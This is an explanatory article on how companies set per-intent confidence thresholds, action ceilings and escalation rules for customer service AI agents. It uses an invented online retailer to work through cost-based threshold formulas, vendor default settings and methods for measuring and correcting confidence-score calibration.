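# Confidence thresholds and safe zones for customer service AI agents

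## What a customer service agent decides, and the two limits placed on it

A customer service AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and handles customers' requests. It answers questions, looks up orders and, where the company permits, changes records and moves money. Customers reach it through a website, an app, email or phone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a growing share of requests to such agents comes from other AI agents and browsers acting for a consumer.

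The agent will sometimes be wrong, so the company has to decide what the agent may do before a person reviews the case. It does this mainly through two limits, a confidence threshold and a safe zone. The agent's confidence score is a number meant to express how likely the agent is to be right about a case. When the score falls below the confidence threshold, the agent must ask the customer a question or pass the case to a human. The safe zone is the set of actions the company decides in advance that the agent may take without human approval, with caps on their value and frequency. An action outside the zone needs a person's approval, however high the score.

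### From matching questions to taking actions

Chatbots had thresholds before they had much power to act. Older chatbots worked by matching a customer's message to an intent, meaning a kind of request such as "refund" or "order status". Designers wrote sample phrases and a scripted response for each intent. Dialogflow, Google's toolkit for building such bots, compares the message with the sample phrases and scores each possible intent between 0 and 1. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* explains that the top intent counts as a match if its score reaches the threshold, and that otherwise the bot uses a fallback. Google Cloud's *Default intents* gives "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" as an example of the stock fallback reply.

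NICE CXone's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback* describes two thresholds, one for what the customer means and one for what the bot should do next. The second defaults to 40%. The bot can also ask the customer to confirm its guess before handing the conversation to a person. Cognigy divides the scores into bands, so the bot accepts a clear match, asks again about a doubtful one and rejects the rest.

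Language models changed how agents choose what to do. Microsoft's *Orchestrate agent behavior with generative AI (preview)* contrasts "classic" agents, which start the scripted topic that best fits the customer's words, with "generative" agents, which choose their own actions and sources of knowledge. According to Microsoft, the language model in a generative agent interprets the request, breaks it into steps, selects tools and carries out the plan. A tool here is a function in the company's systems that the model can call, for example to fetch an order or issue a refund. Robinson and Geiszler, in *A New Way of Building! Child Agents, Instructions, and Descriptions*, present this design as the default for new agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents.

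The old threshold therefore covers only part of the problem. A Dialogflow score reflects confidence about which intent a message expresses, but an agent that calls tools can identify the intent correctly and still open the wrong order, misread the returns policy or enter the wrong amount. A score that covers all of these steps is much harder to obtain.

Mistakes are also more serious now, because a wrong action persists after the conversation ends, while a misunderstood question wastes only a few seconds and some of the customer's patience. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes a rental-listings company whose assistant began by answering questions. The company planned to have it look up accounts next and later change them, and the article observes that each step adds risk as well as value. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an issued refund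 or a cancelled reservation may require compensation rather than rollback, meaning that the company cannot simply restore the earlier state and has to put things right some other way.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined how agents performed on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. It separated steps that change something from steps that only gather information. Each extra or missing state-changing step was associated with a 55% to 96% drop in the odds of success, depending on the model and the domain, while each extra or missing look-up was associated with a drop of at most 19%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because τ-bench fails any run that leaves the database in the wrong final state. But the distinction matters in a real shop too, because an extra refund costs money while an extra look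 at an order does no harm.

### The retailer and its four intents

The examples from here on use an invented online retailer. Its customers send four kinds of requests, and the last column of the table below gives a first version of its safe zone.

| Intent | What the agent would do | What a mistake leaves behind | Safe zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Look up the order and report on it | A misinformed customer, who probably writes again | Inside |
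| Address change | Replace the delivery address on an order | A parcel at the wrong door | Inside until the parcel ships |
| Refund | Send money back to the customer | A loss that is awkward to recover | Inside up to 50 dollars |
| Change of account email | Replace the address that controls the account | Possibly a stranger in control of the account | Outside |

The 50-dollar limit is an action ceiling, which caps the consequence of any single unapproved action. The retailer would also set an aggregate ceiling, which caps the total of all unapproved refunds over a period such as a day, because a hundred small refunds can cost as much as one large one.

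"Action" here means anything the agent does that has an effect, including stating a policy on which the customer will rely. If the agent answers an order status question and adds that returns are free for 60 days when the real limit is 30, the retailer may be bound by the longer period. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite a tribunal ruling that held an airline liable for its chatbot. Order status is therefore the least risky of the four intents only if the agent limits its reply to the order.

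### One message from arrival to outcome

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle she ordered last week arrived cracked and that she would like her money back.

The agent first identifies the customer's intent, which here is plainly a refund. If she had written only that the kettle was cracked and asked someone to sort it out, she might have wanted a replacement, and the score for "refund" should be lower. The first threshold applies to this score. If the score is too low, the agent asks her what she wants, which is easy because she is still there to answer.

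Next the agent establishes who she is, fetches her order and reads the returns policy. None of this alters a record, but the safe zone already matters because the company chooses which systems the agent can reach. Dharmapuri, in *Balancing Agentic AI Autonomy and Boundedness in Contact Centers*, points out that an agent with read-only access can gather context without being able to act on it. Reading still carries risks. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file discloses information even if it changes nothing, so the shop policy in τ-bench requires the agent to authenticate each customer and refuse requests about anyone else.

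The agent then proposes an exact action: refund 38 dollars for this kettle to the card that paid for it. Both limits apply before any money moves. If the refund's score reaches the refund threshold, its size is inside the zone, and it fits under the day's total, the agent issues it and tells the customer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the tests in one rule, under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below the threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The retailer lets small refunds through because it can afford to lose the money, though a strict reader of that rule might send every refund to a person because refunds are hard to reverse.

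Some designs don't leave this choice to the language model. *How to Build an AI Support Agent That Knows When Not to*, from freeCodeCamp, describes a support agent in which a short ordinary program routes each ticket without calling a model.

If the proposal fails a test, the agent can ask or escalate. Escalating means passing a case, or one proposed action, to a human instead of completing it. If the kettle had cost 80 dollars, a person would need to approve only the refund, and the agent could continue the rest of the conversation. If the agent still can't tell what the customer wants after two attempts, it should escalate the whole case. According to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, OpenAI advises developers to have a human step in when an action is high-risk or an agent fails repeatedly.

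Asking customers works only when they have the missing information. They know whether they want a replacement, but they are poor judges of whether the policy entitles them to a refund. Their confirmation also can't establish who they are, because an impostor would confirm an email change as readily as the real owner.

The τ-bench shop has only one of the two limits. Its agent has seven tools that change records, including tools for returns and addresses, but none that changes an account's email. Before any change, it must describe the action and get an explicit yes. Yao and colleagues instruct it to transfer a customer to a human if and only if the request falls outside the scope of its actions. A request to change an email address would therefore go to a person, as at the invented retailer. But because the instructions include no condition about confidence, the agent would not transfer a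 return request that it only half understands.

The agent decides whether to proceed throughout the conversation, not just once near the end. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, observe that every tool call and every reply contains an implicit choice to go ahead rather than ask for guidance. A ten-step conversation about a kettle contains ten such choices, including the one to promise the money by Friday.

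### How unsure, and how much harm

A threshold limits how unsure the agent may be when it acts, and a zone limits how much harm one mistake can do. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that a company must build them as separate controls because neither can replace the other. The retailer's cases support this.

An agent can be confident and wrong. For example, an impostor might write in with a real customer's name, a genuine order number and a plausible story about a lost inbox, and ask for a new account email. Because the details fit, the confidence score is high and the request clears any threshold the retailer would realistically set, so only the safe zone stops it. An agent can also be unsure about something small, such as which of two $12 items a customer has sent back. The refund is well inside the zone, so without a threshold the agent would guess, and keep guessing in every similar case that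 week. The aggregate ceiling would eventually stop it but would not make its guesses more accurate. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about access permissions: an agent's authority to issue refunds up to a set amount does not settle whether it should issue a particular refund.

Some errors pass both tests. If the agent is confident but wrong that a 45-dollar return arrived in time, it will issue the refund. The 50-dollar ceiling is best understood as the most the retailer is willing to lose on one such mistake. A lower ceiling would also have a drawback. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a narrow scope for agents that handle refund disputes and account changes for the general public, but acknowledges that an agent with less room to act is less useful.

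"Safe zone" is an informal term with no standard definition, and writers use several others. Dharmapuri uses "boundedness" and "bounded autonomy", which cover both the knowledge and the tools an agent can use. The second phrase also appears in the title of *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026). Patel's *The AI Permission Map Every CX Leader Needs Before Scaling Support* proposes a "permission map" that separates what an agent may say, recommend and do. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer "bounded action authority", the narrowest of these terms, which means a hard limit on the consequences of any action the agent takes alone.

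These writers also disagree about what belongs inside the safe zone. Dharmapuri would let an agent handle password resets alone but send refund requests to a supervisor. Patel rates account resets and credential changes as critical, a grade above refunds, and wants independent authentication for them. The risk depends largely on how the reset works. A link sent to the address already on file is of little use to an impostor who cannot open that inbox, but one who changes the address will receive every later reset link. The retailer therefore keeps email changes outside its safe zone and small refunds inside.

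How tight either limit should be depends on the deployment's error profile, meaning how often the agent errs, on which intents, and with what consequences. An overall error rate leaves out the intents and the consequences. If the agent gets two cases in a hundred wrong, the retailer has two annoyed customers if both concern order status, but two people may have lost their accounts if both are email changes. On the day of launch, the retailer can estimate the consequences fairly well, since it knows what a kettle sells for and what a hijacked account leads to, but it does not know how often each error will occur. It can therefore draw a cautious safe zone straight away from the consequences alone, while setting a threshold also requires some idea of how often cases with a given score turn out to be wrong.

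## Setting a confidence threshold for each intent from the costs of error

A company can work out a threshold from two prices: what a wrong action costs and what a person's review costs. Suppose for now that the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all cases scored 0.9, exactly 90% turn out right. Let p be the score, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the labor cost of an escalation. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. If it escalates, the company pays c_l. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × c_w is no more than c_l, which rearranges to:

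p ≥ 1 − c_l / c_w

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.90. If an error costs less than a review, the threshold is below zero and the agent should always act.

C. K. Chow derived the rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) covers the wider problem of choosing when different mistakes have different costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the rule to agents built on language models and prove in their first theorem that every other threshold has a higher expected cost.

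By the same algebra, each case that a misplaced threshold puts on the wrong side costs the company c_w times the distance between the case's score and the correct threshold. A small misplacement therefore costs little unless the errors are serious.

### The retailer's four thresholds

A review costs the fictional retailer 4 dollars. For each intent, the table shows the retailer's estimate of the cost of one error, the resulting threshold, and the average loss if the agent acts on a case scored 0.90.

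| Intent | Cost of one error | Threshold | Average loss from acting at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | $8 | 0.50 | $0.80 |
| Address change | $40 | 0.90 | $4 |
| Refund | $60 | 0.933 | $6 |
| Change of account email | $2,000 | 0.998 | $200 |

The 8-dollar cost covers a second contact from a misinformed customer, and the 40-dollar cost covers a replacement parcel. The refund cost is based on a payment at the 50-dollar ceiling plus 10 dollars of staff time to correct the mistake. The 2,000-dollar cost covers a hijacked account, including the fraudulent orders and the work of restoring the account.

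Real companies have to estimate these figures, and the cost of an error is usually harder to estimate. For a system that moderates online content, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, but had to project the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. If the retailer's refund figure is wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.867 to 0.967.

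Suppose the retailer used a threshold of 0.90 for every intent. An order status question scored 0.85 would go to a person, which would cost $4 to avoid an average loss of $1.20. If the safe zone included email changes, the agent would complete one scored 0.95, saving a $4 review but losing $100 on average. Raising the single threshold to 0.998 would protect the accounts, but it would also send an order status question scored 0.97 to a person, at a cost of $4 to avoid an average loss of $0.24.

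Even one threshold per intent is a simplification, because the cost of an error can vary within an intent. A mistaken refund of 12 dollars costs the retailer 22 dollars including staff time, which gives a threshold of 0.82. For the 38-dollar kettle, the threshold is 0.917. If a program has access to the refund amount, it can calculate the threshold for each refund.

The method becomes unreliable at very high thresholds, such as the 0.998 for email changes. That threshold allows one error in 500, and the retailer would need to check a great many cases before it could trust a score to be that precise. The formula also gives a rare loss of 2,000 dollars the same weight as a steady loss of 4 dollars per case. A company may reasonably weigh them differently, particularly when much of the harm falls on the customer. Both are reasons to keep email changes outside the safe zone instead of relying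 on a very high threshold.

### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

The basic formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers err at a rate h, and their errors cost as much as the agent's, then escalating costs c_l + h × c_w. The threshold becomes:

p ≥ 1 − h − c_l / c_w

With h at 3%, the refund threshold falls from 0.933 to 0.903. The retailer should measure h on escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average, so people may get more of them wrong.

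For email changes, the same 3% error rate lowers the threshold from 0.998 to 0.968. This drop is mainly a sign that the review is too weak, not a reason to let the agent do more. A 4-dollar review that lets through 3% of impostors costs 64 dollars in total, of which 60 are expected losses. If a more careful identity check cost 20 dollars and reduced the error rate to 0.1%, the total would be 22 dollars and the threshold would rise to 0.989. When errors are very expensive, better review can save far more than the extra labor costs.

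Reviewers can also be scarce. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the cost of escalation as fixed and list this among the limitations of their model. Suppose the thresholds in the table send 500 cases a day to a team that can handle 400. The retailer can add a surcharge to the 4-dollar escalation cost and raise it until the team can handle the volume. A surcharge of 2 dollars lowers the threshold for order status from 0.50 to 0.25, for address changes from 0.90 to 0.85 and for refunds from 0.933 to 0.90, but for email changes only from 0.998 to 0.997. The team therefore gives up the least valuable reviews first. Cutting every threshold by the same amount would also save labor, but it would expose the retailer to much larger losses on the intents where errors cost the most.

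### Wrongly granting and wrongly refusing

So far the only error in a refund case has been paying money that the customer was not owed. An agent that can also refuse refunds can wrongly refuse a customer who is owed one. Let q be the probability that the customer is entitled to the refund. Granting it costs (1 − q) × 60 dollars on average. If the retailer puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at 100 dollars, because the customer may never come back, refusing costs q × 100 dollars on average.

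If a review costs $4, the agent should grant a request when q is at least 0.933, refuse it when q is 0.04 or less, and send everything in between to a person. This means the agent has to be at least 93.3% sure to grant a request and 96% sure to refuse one. A company that sets a threshold only for payments and lets the agent decline requests freely has no control over wrongful refusals, which are the more expensive mistake.

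Without a reviewer, the agent would have to risk one of the two errors. Both decisions have the same expected cost, $37.50, at q = 0.375. A review is worth most near this point because it replaces that loss with a $4 cost.

### Coverage and the automated error rate

Lowering a threshold lets the agent complete more cases, which raises its coverage. If the confidence score predicts errors at all, the added cases are riskier than those the agent already handles, so the automated error rate rises too. Plotting the two against each other shows the coverage and error rate that each threshold would give.

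Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests, and that 500 of them score 0.99, 200 score 0.95, 150 score 0.90, 100 score 0.80 and 50 score 0.60. With perfect calibration, 60-dollar errors, 4-dollar reviews and reviewers who make no mistakes, the retailer has these choices:

| Lowest score the agent completes | Coverage | Errors | Automated error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $2,300 |
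| 0.95 | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | $2,100 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 30 | 3.5% | $2,400 |
| 0.80 | 95% | 50 | 5.3% | $3,200 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% | $4,200 |

Completing cases scored 0.95 and above costs least, consistent with the threshold of 0.933. The error rate across all automated cases is then 2.1%, which is lower than the 5% rate for cases scored 0.95 because the average includes the 500 easy cases. The retailer should therefore judge the next group of cases the agent would take on by that group's own error rate, and stop lowering the threshold once that rate exceeds 4/60, or about 6.7%. The cases scored 0.90 exceed that limit.

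The shape of the curve also shows how useful the score is. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the automated error rate would be 7% at any coverage, and no threshold would help. The retailer could then only complete everything for 4,200 dollars or review everything for 4,000.

A company with checked cases can also test several thresholds on them and choose the one with the lowest cost. Bachar and colleagues did this with part of their data, trying thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70, and the best was consistently near 0.5. A review cost them about 0.64 times as much as an error, so the formula above would give 0.36. Part of the difference comes from their accounting. They add the cost of each error the system misses and subtract the cost of each error a reviewer catches. This doubles the weight of an error and would put the ideal threshold at 0.68. They also removed some of the correct cases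 from the training data, which changes what a given score means. Choosing a threshold by trial can compensate for scores that are not true probabilities, but the result holds only for the costs and mix of cases in the trial.

### Separate thresholds and clarifying questions

Different costs are one reason to give each intent its own threshold, and inaccurate probability estimates are another. Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the exact probabilities, but real classifiers only estimate them, and they may overrate one class while underrating another. *Reject Option with Multiple Thresholds* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that separate thresholds can then produce fewer errors than a single threshold that rejects the same number of cases. So the retailer might need four thresholds even if all four of its errors cost the same.

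The threshold should depend on the action the agent proposes. If the agent mistakes an email change for an order status question, it will only look up an order, so the $8 error cost is still roughly right. If it mistakes an order status question for an email change, the 0.998 threshold rightly applies.

A program can also check whether the top two intents have similar probabilities. *Source code for skfb.estimators._multi_threshold*, from the Python library scikit-fallback, rejects a prediction if its probability is below the threshold for that class or if the top two probabilities are too close together. Suppose "order status" scores 0.52 and "refund" scores 0.46. "Order status" passes its threshold of 0.50, but the customer is nearly as likely to want a refund.

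In a case like this the agent should ask a clarifying question. Suppose each question costs the retailer 50 cents in customers' time and patience and settles 80% of cases, while the rest go to a person at $4 each. Assuming the agent acts correctly once it has a clear answer, asking costs an average of 0.50 + 0.20 × 4, or $1.30. Because this is cheaper than escalating immediately, the score the agent needs before it acts on a refund without asking rises from 0.933 to 0.978.

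Asking the customer a question costs less on average than escalating immediately if the chance that the question settles the case is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of review, which is 12.5% here. The retailer should therefore set a middle band of confidence scores in which the agent asks, but only when the customer can resolve the doubt.

Several products have such a band. In Cognigy it runs from 0.2 to 0.4 by default, but the bot accepts matches in this band without asking if the designer has not written a confirmation sentence for the intent. Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* describes a longer sequence, in which the bot asks the customer to confirm its guess, then to rephrase, then to confirm again, before it gives up or hands the conversation to a person. According to Oracle's *Tune Intent Resolution Before Publishing*, when several intents pass the threshold, the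 bot shows the customer a list to choose from.

A low score can also make the software try again to recognize the intent before anyone has to answer a question. Amazon Lex, a service for building bots, has an optional feature that uses more advanced models to recognize intents. AWS's *NluImprovementSpecification* describes a mode that uses this feature only when the standard method's confidence is low.

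### What the settings in current products control

Most thresholds in customer service products apply to a score for how well the software has recognized an intent. Zendesk describes its score as the certainty that a message matches an intent. Google Cloud's *Agent settings* and AWS's *ConfidenceScore* define the scores in Dialogflow CX and Amazon Lex similarly. Rasa and NICE CXone also have a separate threshold for the bot's next action. The Lex default in the table below comes from a user's post on AWS's forum, *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, and no official figure supports it.

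| Product | What the score covers | Default threshold | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk | Intent | 60 out of 100 | The bot sends a default reply, or none when it automates tickets |
| Rasa 3 | Intent and next action | 0.4 for the next action; 0.7 is an example value for the intent | The bot asks the customer to rephrase |
| Dialogflow CX | Intent | 0.3 | A "no-match" event starts |
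| Amazon Lex V2 | Intent | 0.4, according to the forum user | A fallback intent joins the list of candidates |
| NICE CXone | Intent and next action | 40% for the next action | The bot sends a fallback message and can hand over to a person |

If these scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.3 would be right for an error that costs only 1.4 times as much as a fallback, and 0.6 for one that costs 2.5 times as much. Those ratios are plausible for a bot that can ask the customer to rephrase and whose only possible error is sending the wrong canned answer, but they are far too low for refunds. The scores may not be probabilities, however. Rasa's older documentation page *Confidence and Fallback Intents* warns that Rasa's confidence score is not the true probability of a correct prediction, and advises developers to compare the scores of right and wrong predictions on a test set. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*,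 which covers an earlier version of Lex, calls the score relative and notes that it may change as Amazon improves the service, so a threshold's effect can change even if the company using it leaves it alone.

According to Google Cloud, a developer who enters 0.0 in Dialogflow CX to accept every match gets the default threshold of 0.3 instead. The user who reported the Lex default was asking why a long message triggered the fallback even though the correct intent scored 0.78.

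Few of these settings apply to a single intent. Dialogflow CX allows a separate threshold for each language and each flow (a section of the conversation design), so the retailer could give refunds their own threshold by putting them in a separate flow. Lex has one threshold for each language version of a bot. In Zendesk, a designer can make the reply depend on the score, so a refund dialogue could require 93 even if the bot's general threshold is 60.

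Even then, the threshold would cover only the first step, identifying the intent. Suppose the software is 97% sure that a message is a refund request, and that when it is right, the agent carries out the rest of the refund correctly 92% of the time. The whole action is then right in about 89% of cases, which is below the 93.3% the retailer needs, even though the intent score is above it. The next-action thresholds in Rasa and NICE CXone don't close this gap, because they apply only to the choice of the next step, not to how the agent carries it out.

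Newer products rely less on these settings. Putri (2026), in *Zendesk AI agent intent confidence thresholds in 2026*, describes 60 as a legacy default for scripted dialogues and warns companies not to assume that it governs the procedures Zendesk's newer agents follow. She recommends testing an agent's procedures, escalation rules and permissions separately. In Rasa's newer system, a component interprets each message and issues commands. Rasa's *Command Generator* lists commands for requesting clarification and transferring to a human. A company using such an agent may have no ready-made score to put into the formula.

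### Starting at 85 to 90 percent

Vendors often recommend a starting threshold without asking about the costs of error. My AskAI's *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?* criticizes almost every guide for giving such a number, usually 70% or 80%. Twig's *How to Set a Confidence Threshold So AI Only Answers When Sure* recommends starting at 85% to 90% for all topics. Twig, which sells customer service software, calls this approach proven but cites no measurements comparing it with other starting points.

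The formula gives a threshold of 0.85 when an error costs 6.7 times as much as a review, and 0.90 when it costs 10 times as much. At the retailer's 4 dollars per review, those thresholds suit errors that cost about 27 to 40 dollars. Only address changes fall in that range, at its upper end. Either threshold would send order status questions to people far too often. Letting the agent handle a refund scored 0.90 without review would cost an average of 2 dollars more than reviewing it, while an email change at the same score would cost 196 dollars more.

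Twig tells companies to move on to separate thresholds by topic. For refunds it suggests 92 to 95 percent, which includes the retailer's 0.933. For order tracking it suggests 80 to 85 percent, which would be right only if a misinformed customer cost the retailer at least 20 dollars. For the riskiest topics it offers mandatory human approval as an alternative to a threshold. The retailer would need that option for email changes, because a 95 percent threshold is high enough only for errors that cost up to 80 dollars.

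There is still a case for starting with a high threshold, as Zendesk advises, and lowering it once the company has trained the bot further and heard from its users. Early on, a company doesn't know whether a score of 0.85 means the agent is right 85% of the time, and a high threshold limits the damage if the scores overstate its accuracy. It helps little if the agent gives nearly every case a high score, right or wrong.

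Twig's rule for adjusting the threshold is harder to defend. Twig suggests considering a lower threshold when more than 97% of the agent's own answers are correct, and raising it when fewer than 95% are. In the refund example above, an agent that completes cases scored 0.95 and higher is right 97.9% of the time, so the retailer would consider lowering the threshold, but lowering it to 0.90 would raise the total cost from $2,100 to $2,400. If order status questions had the same scores, the agent would be right 93% of the time if it answered them all, and under Twig's rule, the retailer would raise the threshold. But answering the 50 least certain questions would lose an average of $3.20 per question, less than the $4 cost of a review.

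Zendesk's method is a better starting point because it makes the company think about costs. It asks whether the company would prefer 100 default replies or a mix of right and wrong answers to 100 messages, with the number of wrong answers ranging from 50 down to 20. A company that would accept 30 wrong answers but not 40 in effect puts the cost of an error at 2.5 to 3.3 times that of a default reply, which implies a threshold between 0.60 and 0.70. The retailer could ask itself this question for each intent, but it would need to add mixes with fewer wrong answers. A refund error costs it as much as 15 reviews, so it would reject even the mix with 20 wrong answers and accept at most 6.

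## Where the confidence score comes from and how far it can be trusted

The threshold formula requires a probability, but a language model does not supply one that is ready to use. A company has to obtain a confidence score, check how closely it matches the agent's actual success rate, and usually correct it.

### Six sources of a score

| Source | What it is a score of | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
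| Intent classifier | Which intent the message expresses | A classifier and sample messages for each intent |
| Token probabilities | How predictable the model's own wording was | A provider that returns the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The model's description of its own certainty | Only the model's text |
| Agreement between repeats | How stable the answer is | Several runs per case |
| Retrieval match | How well the documents found fit the question | The search system's scores |
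| Error-prediction model | Whether the agent is right | Some of the scores above, and past cases marked right or wrong |

The classifier's score stops at the meaning of the message, so the other five matter more for an agent that acts.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A program can turn these probabilities into a confidence score by multiplying them, averaging them, or measuring the gap between the two most likely tokens. But one answer can take many forms. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing but split the probability between them. A low score may therefore reflect a choice of phrasing rather than doubt about the fact. One remedy is to make the model answer with a single token. The retailer could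 ask whether the policy allows a refund, accept only 1 for yes or 0 for no, and use the probability of "1" as the score.

Stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a simulated customer support agent give a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence explanation with every action. But the agent generates this score as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the agent succeeds.

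To measure agreement, a program runs the same request several times with some randomness and compares the outcomes. If the returns policy on file is out of date, five runs may agree on a wrong refund. The extra runs can't issue real refunds, so they have to stop at a proposal or use a copy of the shop's systems.

Many agents search the company's help pages before they answer, and the search system scores how well each passage fits the question. A high score shows that the agent found a passage on the right subject, but not that the passage is current or that the agent applied it correctly.

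Only the error-prediction model is designed to directly estimate the chance that the agent is right, which is the quantity the formula uses. To build the model, someone has to check a set of past cases and label each one right or wrong.

### A model trained to predict errors

Bachar and colleagues built a content moderation system in which a language model decided whether a post or video broke a rule. The model answered with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive, and 3 if the rule was unclear. For each answer, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the candidate digits, the model's stated confidence, and whether it had chosen 2 or 3. They then fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, to predict from these signals whether the answer matched the correct label. A final step turned the regression's output into a probability.

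When gpt-4o-mini moderated a set of English texts, trusting every answer cost $127. Escalating on token probabilities alone cost more, between $132 and $138, because it sent over 330 of about 900 items to reviewers. The trained predictor sent 148 items and cut the reported cost to $38.

That figure makes the predictor look better than it is, because it includes the credit for caught errors described earlier. Without that credit, the total is the cost of reviews plus missed errors, and the 148 reviews alone would cost about 80 dollars. Working back from the published totals, the predictor caught about 100 of the 150 errors, so its total cost is roughly 120 dollars, barely less than trusting every answer. Escalation saved little because reviews were so expensive relative to errors. At the retailer's refund prices, catching 100 errors would be worth 6,000 dollars and the 148 reviews would cost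 592.

The gains also varied. On a second set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the reported cost fell from 37 to 22 dollars for gpt-4o-mini, but three open-weight models showed no improvement over the best single score.

Bachar and colleagues removed one group of inputs at a time, and costs usually rose most when they removed the token probabilities. Removing the model's stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so it is useful alongside the other inputs even if it is a poor guide alone. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering made it more confident without improving its calibration, and the researchers left that version out of their results.

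The digits 2 and 3 also separate two kinds of doubt that call for different responses, whereas a single score of 0.7 could come from either. If the retailer's agent can't tell from a photo whether the kettle is cracked, it should ask for a better photo. If the policy doesn't mention gifts, someone at the company has to decide what the rule is.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 refund proposals. The scores are spread as in the earlier refund example, but this time they are too high.

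| Score | Cases | Actually right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 96% | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 82% | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 58% | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The sum of the last column, 0.052, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. With perfect calibration it would be zero.

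A five-point error in the confidence score is expensive here. With the threshold at 0.933, the agent completes the 700 cases scored 0.95 or higher. The retailer expects 15 errors but gets 44, so the total cost is 3,840 dollars instead of the expected 2,100. If the retailer knew the true error rates, it would let the agent complete only the cases scored 0.99, and the total would be 3,200 dollars.

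In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves an upper limit on this kind of loss for a small model that hands difficult work to a larger one. If the threshold is set where acting and escalating cost the same, the extra cost per case is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the score and the true probability. For the retailer, that limit is 60 × 0.052, or $3.12 per case. The actual loss in the example is only $0.64, because a wrong score adds cost only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

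A program can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are useless for choosing which cases to review. In the table, 87.8% of the proposals are right, so a program that gave every case a score of 0.878 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not distinguish right cases from wrong ones. Shaikh therefore treats a high ECE as a warning, but does not take a low one as a guarantee that the scores are useful, and recommends the Brier score as the main measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 if the case is right and 0 if it is wrong. It penalizes uninformative scores as well as inaccurate ones. ECE also depends on how an analyst groups the scores, as Lin and colleagues note, so figures from two vendors may not be comparable.

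The simplest kind of miscalibration is a constant bias. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if every score is too high by μ, the agent behaves as if the threshold were lower by μ. A bias of +0.08, for example, lowers a refund threshold of 0.933 to an effective 0.853. When the agent completes a refund that has an 85.3% chance of being right, the retailer loses $8.80 on average, more than twice the cost of a review.

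The retailer can't fix this by adding 0.08 to the threshold, because that would raise it to 1.013 and no case could pass. If scores were 0.08 too low instead, no case could pass either, and the agent would escalate every refund. In practice, a bias can't stay constant across the whole scale, since scores stop at 1. This is why the gaps in the table shrink near the top, and why the usual corrections adjust scores by varying amounts instead of a fixed one.

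### Ranking and recalibration

Unlike calibration, ranking depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for scores that are no better than chance and 1 for scores that separate right from wrong perfectly. The refund scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.75.

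Calibration and ranking are independent. If the retailer halved every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but calibration would become very poor. The distinction matters because poor calibration is fairly easy to repair afterwards, while poor ranking is not.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct confidence scores. A program converts each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides the result by a constant called the temperature, and converts it back into a score. A temperature above 1 moves the scores towards 0.5. In the refund example, a temperature of 1.5 turns 0.99 into 0.955, 0.95 into 0.877, 0.90 into 0.812, 0.80 into 0.716 and 0.60 into 0.567, all within two percentage points of the true rates. The retailer can then apply its 0.933 threshold to the corrected score, which is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.981 on the original score.

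Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling. It replaces the scores with observed success rates and requires only that the rates never fall as the score rises. In the example the observed rates already rise with the score, so it would replace 0.99 with 96%, 0.95 with 88% and so on. But each of these rates is estimated only from the cases with that score. Only 50 proposals scored 0.60, so the 58% success rate there could easily be off by seven points. Temperature scaling uses all the cases to estimate a single number, but it fits badly if the scores are off in a way that one number can't correct.

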